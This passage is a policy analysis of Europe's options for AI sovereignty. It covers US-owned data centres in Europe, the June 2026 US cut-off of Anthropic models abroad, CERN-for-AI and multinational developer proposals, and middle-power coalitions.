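The central question is whether an American data centre in France would give France power over America or give America power over France. Control over such a site comes in three forms.

| Form of control | What European governments could do | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal jurisdiction | Tax, inspect or requisition the building and its chips | Order the owner to hand over data or stop serving foreigners |
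| Physical control | Cut the power and stop the chips from leaving | Block replacement chips and spare parts |
| Model weights | Perhaps seize a copy, if the developer hasn't deleted it | Stop the developer from supplying new versions or running old ones |

#### Jurisdiction

The group wants to keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction, but American jurisdiction would apply too, because it extends to American companies' operations abroad. The Next Web's *Europe's cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* explains that American authorities can legally compel an American provider to hand over data it stores in Europe, although their access is not automatic or unlimited. According to Science|Business, the European Commission has similarly written that American companies' "sovereign cloud" products leave customers exposed to foreign law and possible disruption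 of the service.

A company that received contradictory orders from Paris and Washington would have to break one of them, and European fines are a much smaller threat than losing its home market. Von Thun expects it to obey Washington, citing the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

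#### The power switch

Juijn's best argument concerns physical control. He told Schaefer that, in the worst case, Europe could cut the power to American data centres, but only if they were on European soil.

Suppose American companies owned two thirds of Europe's 15 per cent share, which is 10 per cent of the world's compute, and had another 60 per cent at home. A blackout in Europe would remove a seventh of their capacity. At the growth rate the group gives for 2031, they would need about eight months to replace it. If Europe had only the 5 or 6 per cent that the group expects under current policy, they would need about three months. In the story, Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind in 2029, so an eight-month delay would worry Washington.

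But cutting the power would also deprive Europe of the services those data centres provide, so the threat is more believable in some situations than in others. When Washington rations inference in 2029, Europe still gets about half of what it had. Cutting the power would destroy much of that half, so few governments would do it. In 2031 Washington threatens to take away everything. If it did, the data centres would be useless to Europeans anyway, and Europe would lose little by cutting their power. The plan might therefore have deterred the ultimatum, but probably not the earlier rationing, which did so much damage.

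How much force the threat to cut power has also depends on what the European sites are used for. A cautious American company would train its models at home and use its European sites to serve Europeans. A blackout would then mainly hurt Europeans, though the company would still lose the use of scarce chips. The more openly European politicians talk about cutting the power, the more cautious the companies will become.

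Once a company has spent $38 billion on a site, it has less bargaining power because it can't move the building. It regains some a few years later, when the chips are obsolete and Europe wants new ones.

#### The weights

Physical control of a data centre would let Europe shut it down, but Europeans couldn't use it without a model to run. The police might seize weights stored on the site, but the developer could delete them remotely or make sure that nobody else could decrypt them. A stolen model would also soon be outdated, because Europe would stop receiving new versions.

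If the Europeans had another good model, they could requisition the machines and keep at least some hospitals and banks running. Without one, they could only retaliate. The lack of a model is a more serious gap in the plan than the question of ownership. The group's forecast does include some sovereign compute projects, for which Europe would use its position in the supply chain to obtain American chips. Those machines would be easier to keep running in a crisis, but they would also need a model.

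American companies would very likely own the rest. American providers already control 70 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure, according to von Thun. *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, finds that American investors finance most data centres in the EU and that planned ones depend heavily on American customers. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that public investment in partnership with American companies would create "a false sense of security". He would rather strengthen Europe's position in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

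#### Customers as an alternative

Von Thun thinks access to its market already gives Europe better leverage. He cites a calculation that, if AI companies could sell only in the United States, they would need to earn $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers. That comes to $2 trillion a year, about twenty times the annualised revenue Anthropic was on course to reach by the end of 2026. He concludes that losing Europe would probably burst the AI bubble.

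The calculation shows that the companies need foreign customers if investors expect returns on that scale, but not that they need European ones, since they could still sell to Japan, India and elsewhere. A commenter on von Thun's essay added that European customers matter less when compute is scarce, a weakness the AI Act shares. Market access works best as leverage when chips are plentiful or investors are nervous, and it could fail in the shortage that the group predicts.

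### Nineteen days in June 2026

In June 2026, the US president signed an executive order on the most capable models. According to the Europe 2031 group, the order asks developers to let the government screen new models for cyber risks. Agencies can use a model for up to thirty days before its release, and the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. Participation is voluntary, and the order has no clause about allies.

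On 12 June the government went much further. According to ICLE, it used export controls to force Anthropic to cut off every user outside the United States from its two most advanced models, overnight and with no exception for allies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) adds that the models returned on 1 July and that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It concludes that the voluntary framework had in practice become a licensing system.

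These events confirm that the risk to access is real, since Washington didn't need a new law, a chip shortage or a quarrel with Europe to cut it off. They also support Kaltheuner's objection to the guaranteed access that the group hopes to negotiate. A government that can cut off all its allies overnight for security reasons could do the same to a country with a signed guarantee, so the guarantee would hold only as long as Washington had little reason to break it.

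How Europe should respond is much less clear. The export controls applied to users, so Parisians would have lost access even if the model had been running in a Paris data centre. ICLE points out that rules requiring European ownership of the cloud would not have preserved access either, because the decisive control was over the models. ICLE still recommends data centres in Europe, under European law, as the most durable source of leverage.

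That would have to work through deterrence, and a nineteen-day block is a poor test of it. No European government would have shut down its own cloud services over two blocked models while it could still use older ones and those of other companies. If Washington had kept the block in place for a year and extended it to every American developer, 55 GW of compute on European soil might have mattered. The quick restoration of access doesn't show that Europe is safe, and nobody has shown that European pressure caused it.

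If access to a model is interrupted for a few weeks, a second supplier is more useful than leverage, because a bank that can switch to another model the same afternoon doesn't need its government to make threats. But a second American supplier only protects against measures that target a single company, so the state of open-weight models matters a great deal.

### How far behind are open models?

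In the story, European alternatives to American models are almost two years behind the frontier in 2029. Today's open models are much closer. Kaltheuner cites Epoch AI's estimate, as of July 2026, that models behind the frontier catch up after three to four months on average, compared with one to two years in 2023 and 2024. She adds that GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches or nearly matches OpenAI's and Anthropic's products on many benchmarks. But in June the Europe 2031 group estimated that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek's V4, was at least six months behind.

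Both estimates may make the open models look better than they are. Developers train with the benchmarks in mind, as Kaltheuner herself warns, and outsiders can't easily compare open models with those that American companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

A gap of a given number of months also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model three or four months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader's. A model 22 months behind would manage tasks only about a seventieth as long. Europeans could accept the shorter gap for most purposes, but the longer one would be close to the collapse in the story.

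So the case for paying a high price for American models rests largely on the gap growing again. The group expects this because AI that speeds up AI research would help the leaders most, and because in its scenario Washington and Beijing restrict open releases after a wave of cyberattacks. Kaltheuner doubts that Beijing would do this, since open models are China's best way to win customers around the world. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but they would fall another month behind with each month that passed. A serious attack with an open model could change Beijing's mind, so a European government shouldn't count on either outcome.

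Physical control over data centres is much more useful with an open model, because Europe could then keep requisitioned machines running. An open model also needs chips of its own to run on. Kaltheuner wants some of that capacity too, and explains why European cloud companies don't provide it. They can't justify buying specialised hardware without customers for large open models, and those customers go to American providers because European companies lack the hardware. She wants governments and public services to place the first orders.

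This would take far less than 55 GW, and part of it would be useful even if the AI boom collapsed. But Europe would still depend on Chinese companies, which make most of the best open models, to keep releasing new ones. Kaltheuner points out, without recommending either course, that Europeans could also adapt existing open models or train smaller ones from scratch. Both would build skills that Europe would still have if the releases stopped.

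## Proposals for a European or joint frontier developer

If European governments seized American data centres in a crisis, they would still need a model to run on them. Several groups have proposed that Europe train its own model, alone or with other middle powers. Cost estimates range from about €30 billion to €800 billion. They differ mainly because a laboratory for original research is a much smaller project than one that has to keep up with OpenAI.

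### How far behind Europe is

The RAND Europe report by Negele and colleagues gives the fullest account of Europe's starting position. The team reviewed about 300 publications between July and November 2025. It bases its window for AGI, 2030 to 2040 or earlier, on expert judgement and three trends: training compute has grown about fivefold a year, training data 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The team saw no evidence of a sharp slowdown before 2030. It calls the window one plausible scenario, so governments should plan for it without assuming it will happen.

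European models were six to twelve months behind the best American and Chinese ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the most advanced model from the French developer Mistral scored 75 per cent. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 85 per cent at a lower price, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88 per cent. Europe produced three notable models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Europe's count excludes Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. European start-ups attracted 6 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI.

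The gap in sales between OpenAI and Mistral was far larger than the gap in quality between their models. OpenAI had annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, when Mistral expected $60 million for the whole year. Negele and colleagues conclude that the best models take most of the market, and doubt that European companies can keep financing their own models. They are probably right, but OpenAI also had a famous product and a head start, so a few points on a benchmark can't explain the whole gap in sales.

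Europe's strengths are harder to turn into an AI model. ASML and the large European market give governments something to bargain with, but according to the report, either would probably bring only limited influence. Britain has the best public-sector expertise. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million and hired leading researchers within three months. The EU's AI Office has far more legal power but started with €46 million.

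Negele and colleagues want the President of the Commission to ask someone of Mario Draghi's standing to lead an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The report would cover how Europe can profit from AGI and stay sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare, and how Europe can help keep the world stable. The lead author would present it to the heads of government at a special event, so that they could endorse it and start negotiating. Negele and colleagues recommend neither building a frontier model nor giving up on one.

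The reasoning is that Europe could lose a great deal either by investing too early or by failing to secure access to AI, and that nobody has compared the options as a whole. This is sensible, but at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can handle would triple during the team's six months of writing.

### How a CERN for AI would work

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, describes how one could work. The new laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and turn the results into usable systems. Its models wouldn't have to match the leading American ones at first, but it should be designed so that it could eventually advance the frontier.

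Its work would fall into four areas:

- basic research, for example on what happens inside a model or how to guarantee limits on its behaviour;
- large models that put promising methods into practice;
- applications such as cyber defence and managing power grids;
- hardware, including chips with built-in features for verifying responsible use.

Basic research would get at least a quarter of the spending on compute and staff, because quick applications might otherwise crowd it out.

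The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay the most, vote and have access to sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and see only the less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud.

A board of national political representatives would set the laboratory's strategy, and management would run daily business without the board's involvement. The Centre prefers politicians to scientists on the board because it expects governments to seek influence anyway and wants them to do so openly. Two independent expert groups would give advice, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and releasing models. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that EU law already provides for.

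The research model comes from ARPA, the American agency that built the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan and then have five to seven years to carry it out, with wide freedom over money and partners. Most programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. Sensitive work, and work that needs a permanent team, such as training large models, would stay in-house. The Centre would accept about one programme in ten reaching its goal, provided the successes were big enough.

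All this would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The Centre for Future Generations expects the laboratory to need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on at most five campuses linked by fast connections. By its figures, buying and connecting about 5,000 of these costs €400 million, so 200,000 would cost €16 billion, about half the budget.

The laboratory would restrict access to its model weights as the models became more dangerous. At first it would publish the weights, so that start-ups could build on them for free. Once a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the laboratory would give the weights only to qualified companies, in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and run the models for customers itself.

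This is a sensible sequence, but its first stage was already out of date by 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos because it was so good at hacking, and a European model of the same quality would probably never be free to download either. The laboratory would then need a sales team and a large stock of chips for inference, which would make it much more like a company than like CERN.

The Centre for Future Generations published its proposal just after DeepSeek had released a very good model with relatively modest resources. The Centre took this as a sign that the richest developer wouldn't necessarily win, though it added that money and chips still mattered. By 2026 it listed a CERN for AI among its long-term options and said the project would first need the compute from special zones for data centres.

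### Building with other middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a wider group of countries build frontier models together. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative hosts the paper, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Maximilian Negele, the lead author of the RAND Europe report.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a middle power without its own frontier model has two bad choices. It can adopt American or Chinese systems and risk data theft, worse terms or a sudden loss of service, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind economically and militarily. A country like France or South Korea probably can't avoid this choice alone, but they think a group of middle powers could.

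The members would combine their computing power and share pre-training, the most expensive part of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. They would also pool specialised data and split the cost of having experts label it. They would focus on areas where scale matters less instead of trying to match the leaders everywhere. Their main product would be reliable AI, which Abecassis and colleagues see as an unmet need in industries that can't use a tool they don't control or trust.

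Talent seems to be these countries' strongest asset. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. But that count would include a Frenchwoman who has worked in California for fifteen years, so it doesn't measure how many researchers would move back. American companies can afford to make staying very attractive.

The computing argument is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues believe that existing, planned and other attainable chips would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. The need for more investment matters more, because if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster just large enough for a frontier model in 2027 would be a fifth of the necessary size in 2028 and a twenty-fifth in 2029. Many of the chips in these countries also belong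 to American companies or serve American customers, so the members couldn't simply pool them.

New chips would mostly have to come from Nvidia, under American export rules. A joint developer or a CERN for AI would therefore make its members less dependent on American models, but they would still depend on the US government for access to new chips.

### Are CERN and Airbus good precedents?

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as examples of countries succeeding together at something too big for any one of them. Both projects succeeded, but without having to move quickly.

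CERN was founded in 1954. Its members contribute according to their national income and publish the results, and nobody loses customers if a discovery comes a year late. Its council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008. CERN also benefited from the US Congress's decision in 1993 to cancel a more powerful American collider. Europe could take the lead in AI in a similar way if American investors lost patience, which is roughly what happens in the Centre's Plateau scenario, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

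CERN for AI would spend €10–12 billion a year, around eight times CERN's annual budget. Most of its chips would be obsolete within a few years, whereas physicists can use a collider tunnel for decades.

Airbus is a closer comparison, since it had to win customers from a dominant American industry. France and Germany launched it in 1970, its first airliner entered service in 1974, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Governments supported it with loans in difficult years. Airlines wanted a second supplier, and a slightly less advanced aeroplane could still carry their passengers profitably for twenty years.

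AI may lack that last advantage. The Czech essay *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026) cites an estimate that the market pays a hundred times more for American frontier models than for those of a European "fast follower". If that reflects what customers want, a European developer whose models were almost as good would earn very little while it caught up, which took Airbus decades.

Airbus also shows the risk of dividing work among countries. Its A380 was about two years late, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used incompatible versions of the same design software. A joint AI developer would face similar pressure to give every paying country a site. CERN for AI proposes spreading the less sensitive research across Europe in response, which seems a good compromise as long as the members keep the training of large models in one organisation.

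### What Europe has in late 2026

France, Germany and the Commission have announced a Frontier AI Initiative, the nearest thing to an official CERN for AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations, it would be the world's "best funded non-profit" frontier AI initiative and offer competitive salaries, scientific freedom and access to efficient computing. It could easily be the best-funded non-profit and still have a small fraction of the leading developers' budgets, because they can raise money from investors who expect a profit. The Centre adds that from 2027 only organisations with budgets in the billions will be able to train frontier models. It was unclear how the initiative would be carried out when Negele and colleagues wrote about it in December 2025.

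The European Commission has also launched a Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will choose one European proposal to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters. The model is supposed to beat the best existing systems on a range of tests, which is much harder than reaching the minimum size.

Mistral is the only European company that already sells general-purpose models on a significant scale. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. The total is about a twentieth of what CERN for AI would cost. The essay *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* calls the company's models the best outside the United States and China, though somewhat behind the leaders, and argues that Europe should keep strategic control of it. Backing Mistral would be quicker than founding a laboratory, but Europe would depend on one firm's success.

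European developers' sales show some signs of growth. Nič reports that these developers together earn just under 2 per cent of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which has reached about $100 billion. That would be nearly $2 billion, compared with the $60 million that Mistral alone had expected for 2025. European sales therefore seem to have grown by a larger percentage than the leaders', though from a tiny base. But Europe's output of models hasn't grown. 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese report, puts the number of notable models in 2025 at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 2 for Europe, including Britain.

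The EU is relying on gigafactories for computing power. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the competition started on 30 July. In November, von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI and chair of Siemens's supervisory board, has the much larger target of raising Europe's share of world AI compute from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. He gave von der Leyen his blueprint on 30 November 2026, four months early because AI was moving so fast. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish report, adds that he wants a European design house for chips, and European language and industry models for research and cybersecurity.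 The blueprint is advice, not EU policy, and the Commission will review it.

Three texts have now proposed a target of 15 per cent. The Europe 2031 group proposed it in June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager set the same target in September. The repetition is evidence of political momentum but doesn't show that 15 per cent is the right number.

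The table converts these plans into computing equipment at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt and an exchange rate of about $1.15 to the euro. The envoy's target uses McKinsey's forecast for 2030. The last row comes from the September strategy.

| Plan | Money | Equipment it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years, about half of it for chips | 0.5 GW |
| Seven gigafactories | About €30 billion | 0.9 GW at most |
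| The envoy's 15 per cent | About €700 billion, much of it presumably American | 21 GW |
| A serious attempt to catch up | About €800 billion over three years | 24 GW at most |

Together, the seven gigafactories would have slightly less computing power than Anthropic's site in Indiana has now and supply less than a twentieth of the envoy's target. They could train useful models, but if the EU divides that computing power among seven sites and hundreds of users, no single European developer will have enough to train a frontier model.

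Snabe isn't trying to create a frontier developer. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that he advised commissioners in September to raise productivity with AI and not to chase American and Chinese models. So the EU's most ambitious computing target comes from someone who doesn't want Europe to be a contender in general-purpose AI.

### Why Europe might still catch up

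The optimists mostly accept that Europe can't outspend the leaders. They hope that it can get around the need to.

#### New architectures

Today's leading models have fairly similar designs, and nobody knows whether a different one would work better. If someone found a method that needed much less computing power, or gave far more reliable answers, America's data centres would matter less. Some experts consulted by the European Commission's AI Office recommended backing a few risky projects of this kind, including alternatives to the current approach. Europe has the scientists for it, and a public laboratory can wait longer for results than a company can.

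But a breakthrough has to stay in Europe long enough to be useful. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had released a comparable one by January 2025. CERN for AI would publish most of its research, so an American company could copy a new method within months and run it on many more chips. Europe would keep a lasting lead only if extra chips hardly improved the method, or if the laboratory kept it secret, which conflicts with the transparency the Centre wants. The world would still gain from more reliable AI, which is a good reason to fund the research.

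#### Industrial data

Europe has many machines, hospitals and engineers, and the companies that run them have data that isn't on the internet. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) summarises the envoy's view that this will put Europe in a perfect position to lead as AI moves from screens into physical industries. Snabe, quoted in Vyggo's *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), names industrial expertise, high-quality data and a focus on safety as the basis for leadership. Nineteen EU countries are planning a joint industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion, according to Krempl's *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (2026).

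Negele and colleagues point out that the EU already promised an advantage from industrial data in its 2020 data strategy, but that this data remains scattered and mostly unused. Developers also rely more and more on data that AI systems generate, which takes chips to produce. Industrial data may be harder to replace this way, since a model can generate maths problems and check its own answers but can't as easily generate accurate data on how a particular steel mill behaves.

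China is a bigger problem for this plan than the United States. Fortune (2026) suggests that China, with its approach of putting AI directly into machinery, may be Europe's stronger competitor here. 凤凰网 reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59 per cent of the world total, and that Siemens' industrial AI agent has spread fastest there. European companies could still do well in factory AI, as they do in machine tools. That would make Europe richer but wouldn't give it a general-purpose model to fall back on.

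#### Pooled demand

A European developer needs customers as well as chips. In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel criticises the EU's focus on hardware, arguing that Europe lacks the surrounding markets an AI business needs, such as large-scale business outlets for its models. If the EU's 27 governments promised to buy from a European developer for ten years, the developer could borrow against those contracts, much as early orders from national airlines helped Airbus.

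The Record reports that the Commission will also explore pooling demand through joint procurement, but its purpose is to obtain access to frontier models. Those models mostly come from abroad, so this may get Europeans better terms, but it sends their money to the companies that a European developer would have to catch up with. Buying European also causes problems if the product is worse, as the hospitals in *Europe 2031* discover. Governments could limit the damage by reserving contracts for European developers only where a year-old model is good enough.

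### Why it probably can't

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which Aghion, Vestager and others supported, concentrates on securing access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive. According to Nič, the strategy estimates the cost at roughly €800 billion for the first three years and considers a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option. Bengio, who co-wrote the multinational blueprint a year earlier, sits on the strategy's expert council, although membership doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation.

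This is about 25 times the budget of CERN for AI, partly because the figure is more recent. The Centre for Future Generations cites a finding that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, €30–35 billion would have grown to €130–150 billion in the twenty months between the two documents. The rest of the difference is mainly because the strategy's hypothetical project has to match the leaders, which was not a requirement for CERN for AI.

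Europe is rich enough to pay €800 billion, which comes to about 1.4 per cent of the EU's GDP each year, though that yearly sum is more than the EU's entire annual budget. Chatham House's *The industrial age returns* (2025) repeats Draghi's finding that Europe has the capital but can't mobilise it. In 2022 EU pension funds held assets worth about 32 per cent of GDP, or roughly €5 trillion, and put 0.018 per cent of them into venture capital, compared with 1.9 per cent in the United States. Even at the American rate, they would have had only about €100 billion invested in start-ups of every kind. Governments would therefore have to borrow most of the money or persuade foreigners to provide it.

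Europe trains many good AI researchers but loses many of the best to American companies, which pay more and have the chips to let them work on larger models. A sense of mission can attract some of them back, and the British institute shows that a government can hire quickly if it drops its usual pay rules. But researchers who want to work at the frontier have little reason to join a laboratory that is a year behind it, and the laboratory can't catch up without them.

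AI that helps with AI research is the hardest obstacle to overcome with money. Negele and colleagues expect it to widen the gap, because the leaders can use their best models to build the next ones before anyone else has access. Even without this effect, a European developer would have to progress almost 40 per cent faster than the leaders to close a nine-month gap in two years, making 33 months of progress in 24. If AI made the leaders 50 per cent faster and the Europeans only 20 per cent faster, the gap would grow over those two years from nine months of progress to about sixteen.

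Copying is easier than inventing, which gives followers one advantage. They know which approaches worked and can learn from published research and open models. This is why developers behind the frontier have managed to stay close to it. It helps them much less to catch up completely, because by then there is nothing left to copy.

### Is second place worth paying for?

A European developer could be useful even if its models were a year behind the leading ones. They would struggle commercially against better American models and free Chinese ones, but might be quite valuable as insurance. If Washington cut off access to American models, European hospitals and ministries could keep working with the older European ones.

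The strategy's warning about half-hearted attempts applies mainly to projects whose backers promise to win. If a government spent €100 billion on a rival to OpenAI that ended up two years behind, it would have wasted most of the money. Spending a few billion a year on a reliable fallback would have a more predictable result. Mistral or the Frontier AI Initiative could probably provide such a fallback at roughly their present scale, as long as they had guaranteed use of a gigafactory.

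The main objection to a European frontier developer is that Europeans can already download good Chinese models for free. A European developer would be useful as insurance only if China stops releasing these models or Europeans can't trust them with sensitive work. Both seem likely enough to justify modest spending.

### What to expect by 2028

The two cases imply different things for the end of 2028. The thresholds in this table are rough.

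| Sign | If Europe can catch up | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Best European general-purpose model | Within six months of the best American one | More than a year behind |
| Computing power | One European or joint developer controls at least a gigawatt | Many users share the gigafactories |
| European developers' sales | Over 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Still around 2 per cent or less |
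| Researchers | Whole teams move from American laboratories to Europe | The best continue to leave |
| Industrial AI | Factories outside Europe buy European models | European factories mostly run American or Chinese ones |

The right-hand column looks much more likely for general-purpose models. The outcome for industrial AI is less certain, and Europe could succeed there while failing on every other line.

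The first line could be misleading. If other companies follow Anthropic in pausing the general release of new frontier models, European models will seem to catch up with the public ones while the gap to unreleased ones grows. Progress could also stall for everyone, and Europe would then catch up without having found a better strategy. Computing power and the movement of researchers are harder to misread.

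Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial AI, which sets a deadline between November 2027 and May 2028. A frontier developer has even less time, because data centres take long to build and chips take long to deliver. A European project hoping to train a frontier model in 2028 needs a budget, a site and a chip order in 2027.

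## Proposals for Europe as ally, broker or non-participant

A European frontier model looks unlikely by 2028, so several writers have asked how Europe could matter without one. It could bargain alongside other middle powers, help the United States and China check that both are keeping an agreement, or leave the frontier race and concentrate on using AI well.

| Role | What Europe offers | Who must accept it | What could break it |
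|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Customers, money, industrial data and chip machinery | Japan, South Korea and other partners, with Washington at least tolerating it | Members make separate deals with Washington |
| Broker | Inspectors and technology for checking agreements | Washington and Beijing | One of them sees Europe as the other's ally |
| Non-participant | Useful AI for its own people and firms | Foreign suppliers of open models and chips | Frontier models pull far ahead, or the supply stops |

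### A coalition for choice

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, makes the most detailed case for the ally role. It argues that no middle power can match the superpowers in everything from chips to applications, but that Europe, Japan and South Korea can keep dependence from turning into subordination. They would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would still buy American technology and use Chinese open models.

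The proposal depends partly on portability, meaning that a customer can move its data and software to another supplier at a reasonable cost, and on choice, meaning that there is another supplier worth moving to. A hospital that uses an American cloud needs both, because the right to leave is useless if nobody else can run its systems, and a good alternative doesn't help much if moving takes three years.

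Brookings sees the best opening for new suppliers in industrial AI, because American platforms are less entrenched in factories than in offices. China is already very strong there, so the coalition would avoid competing on price. It would concentrate on places such as power grids, hospitals, ports and railways, where regulators may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is. This market is much smaller than industrial AI as a whole, but its customers have a reason to pay extra even if the product is no better.

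Governments would be the first customers. Brookings wants the members to commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories and to open these tenders to each other's companies. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so half a per cent of that would be €10 billion a year, without new taxes or joint debt. The gigafactories are due to get at most that much public money in total. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings would aggressively use their security exceptions.

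Even so, Brookings thinks that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that the most plausible European and national instruments can provide only tens of billions. It also warns against repeating Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product. It suggests starting with one joint project built around Noetra, a Japanese venture developing AI for robots and backed by 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the coalition's first project would depend on American export licences.

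In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) thinks it is dangerous to let European factories build American frontier models into production. Brookings similarly worries that data would pile up in the supplier's systems and that workers would learn skills useful only on its platform. Portability is a good answer if governments insist on it before the factory installs anything, because the supplier has little reason to agree afterwards.

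### Why members might leave

The members would all need chips from Nvidia. A joint order might get them a better price, but it wouldn't produce more chips when Nvidia is sold out, and each government would then be tempted to ask for its own delivery first. They would find it easier to cooperate as sellers. Europe makes lithography machines, South Korea makes advanced memory chips and Japan makes semiconductor materials. American industry needs all of these, and the three hardly compete with one another to sell them.

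But Brookings doesn't want the members to use these positions to exert pressure, because that would invite a confrontation with Washington. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) puts more weight on such chokepoints and considers them valuable in almost every technological future. A coalition could follow both pieces of advice for a while by making America's dependence on its members visible without threatening anyone. If Washington cut off a member anyway, the others would have to decide whether to withhold memory chips or machine parts, and they would probably disagree.

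Members of a coalition between Europe, Japan and South Korea would disagree because some need American protection much more than others. South Korea and Japan host American troops, as do several EU countries. Brookings expects Washington might respond to a coalition with licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance that the EU had joined in June. According to the draft, signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The obvious target is a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. It isn't publicly known whether the US government sent the letter.

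Washington could also reward countries with access one at a time, which would give each member something of its own to lose. Winter-Levy reports that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June cut-off.

An example with invented numbers shows how a coalition might break up. Membership is worth 10 to each of three countries. Washington offers 8 to any country that leaves, and a country that leaves can still use shared models and contracts worth 4. One country relies on American troops, and American pressure reduces the value of its membership by 5 for as long as it stays.

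| | Staying | Leaving | Leaving without the shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that Washington can't easily pressure | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Country that relies on American troops | 5 | 12 | 8 |

Without further rules, all three would leave. Brookings proposes that only countries that keep contributing should have access to the shared computing, models and tenders. That would keep the two less exposed countries in, but the third would still gain 3 by leaving. If its departure ended the coalition and left the others with 4 each, they would lose 12 between them, so they could give it 3 to stay and still be better off.

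South Korea would want security in return, and Europe can't replace the American troops stationed there. The coalition therefore seems most likely to hold together on matters Washington can tolerate, such as portability standards and reciprocal procurement. Europe would need the coalition most in a dispute over chip exports, where it would be least reliable.

The EU has the same problem internally. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) criticises *Europe 2031* for imagining the EU largely through France, Germany and the Commission, and proposes starting from the different strengths and vulnerabilities of all 27 members. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht adds that middle powers lack the motivation to make any plan.

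They do cooperate more loosely. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026), in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, mapped the EU's AI partnerships with twelve countries and found that others seek Europe out as a partner. Canada prefers coalitions on single issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Some Canadian foreign policy experts go further and call for Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter, according to Tapscott (2026) in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*. A single-issue coalition is easier to keep together because no member has to risk its whole relationship with Washington over it.

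The research group Forethought suggests a different bargain, in which middle powers help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. This would suit countries that depend on American troops. But Forethought admits that the reward is hard to guarantee. A country that has handed over everything useful can't do much if Washington then withholds the reward. Europe would be safer offering help that it has to keep renewing, such as maintaining ASML's machines.

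### Verification as a European service

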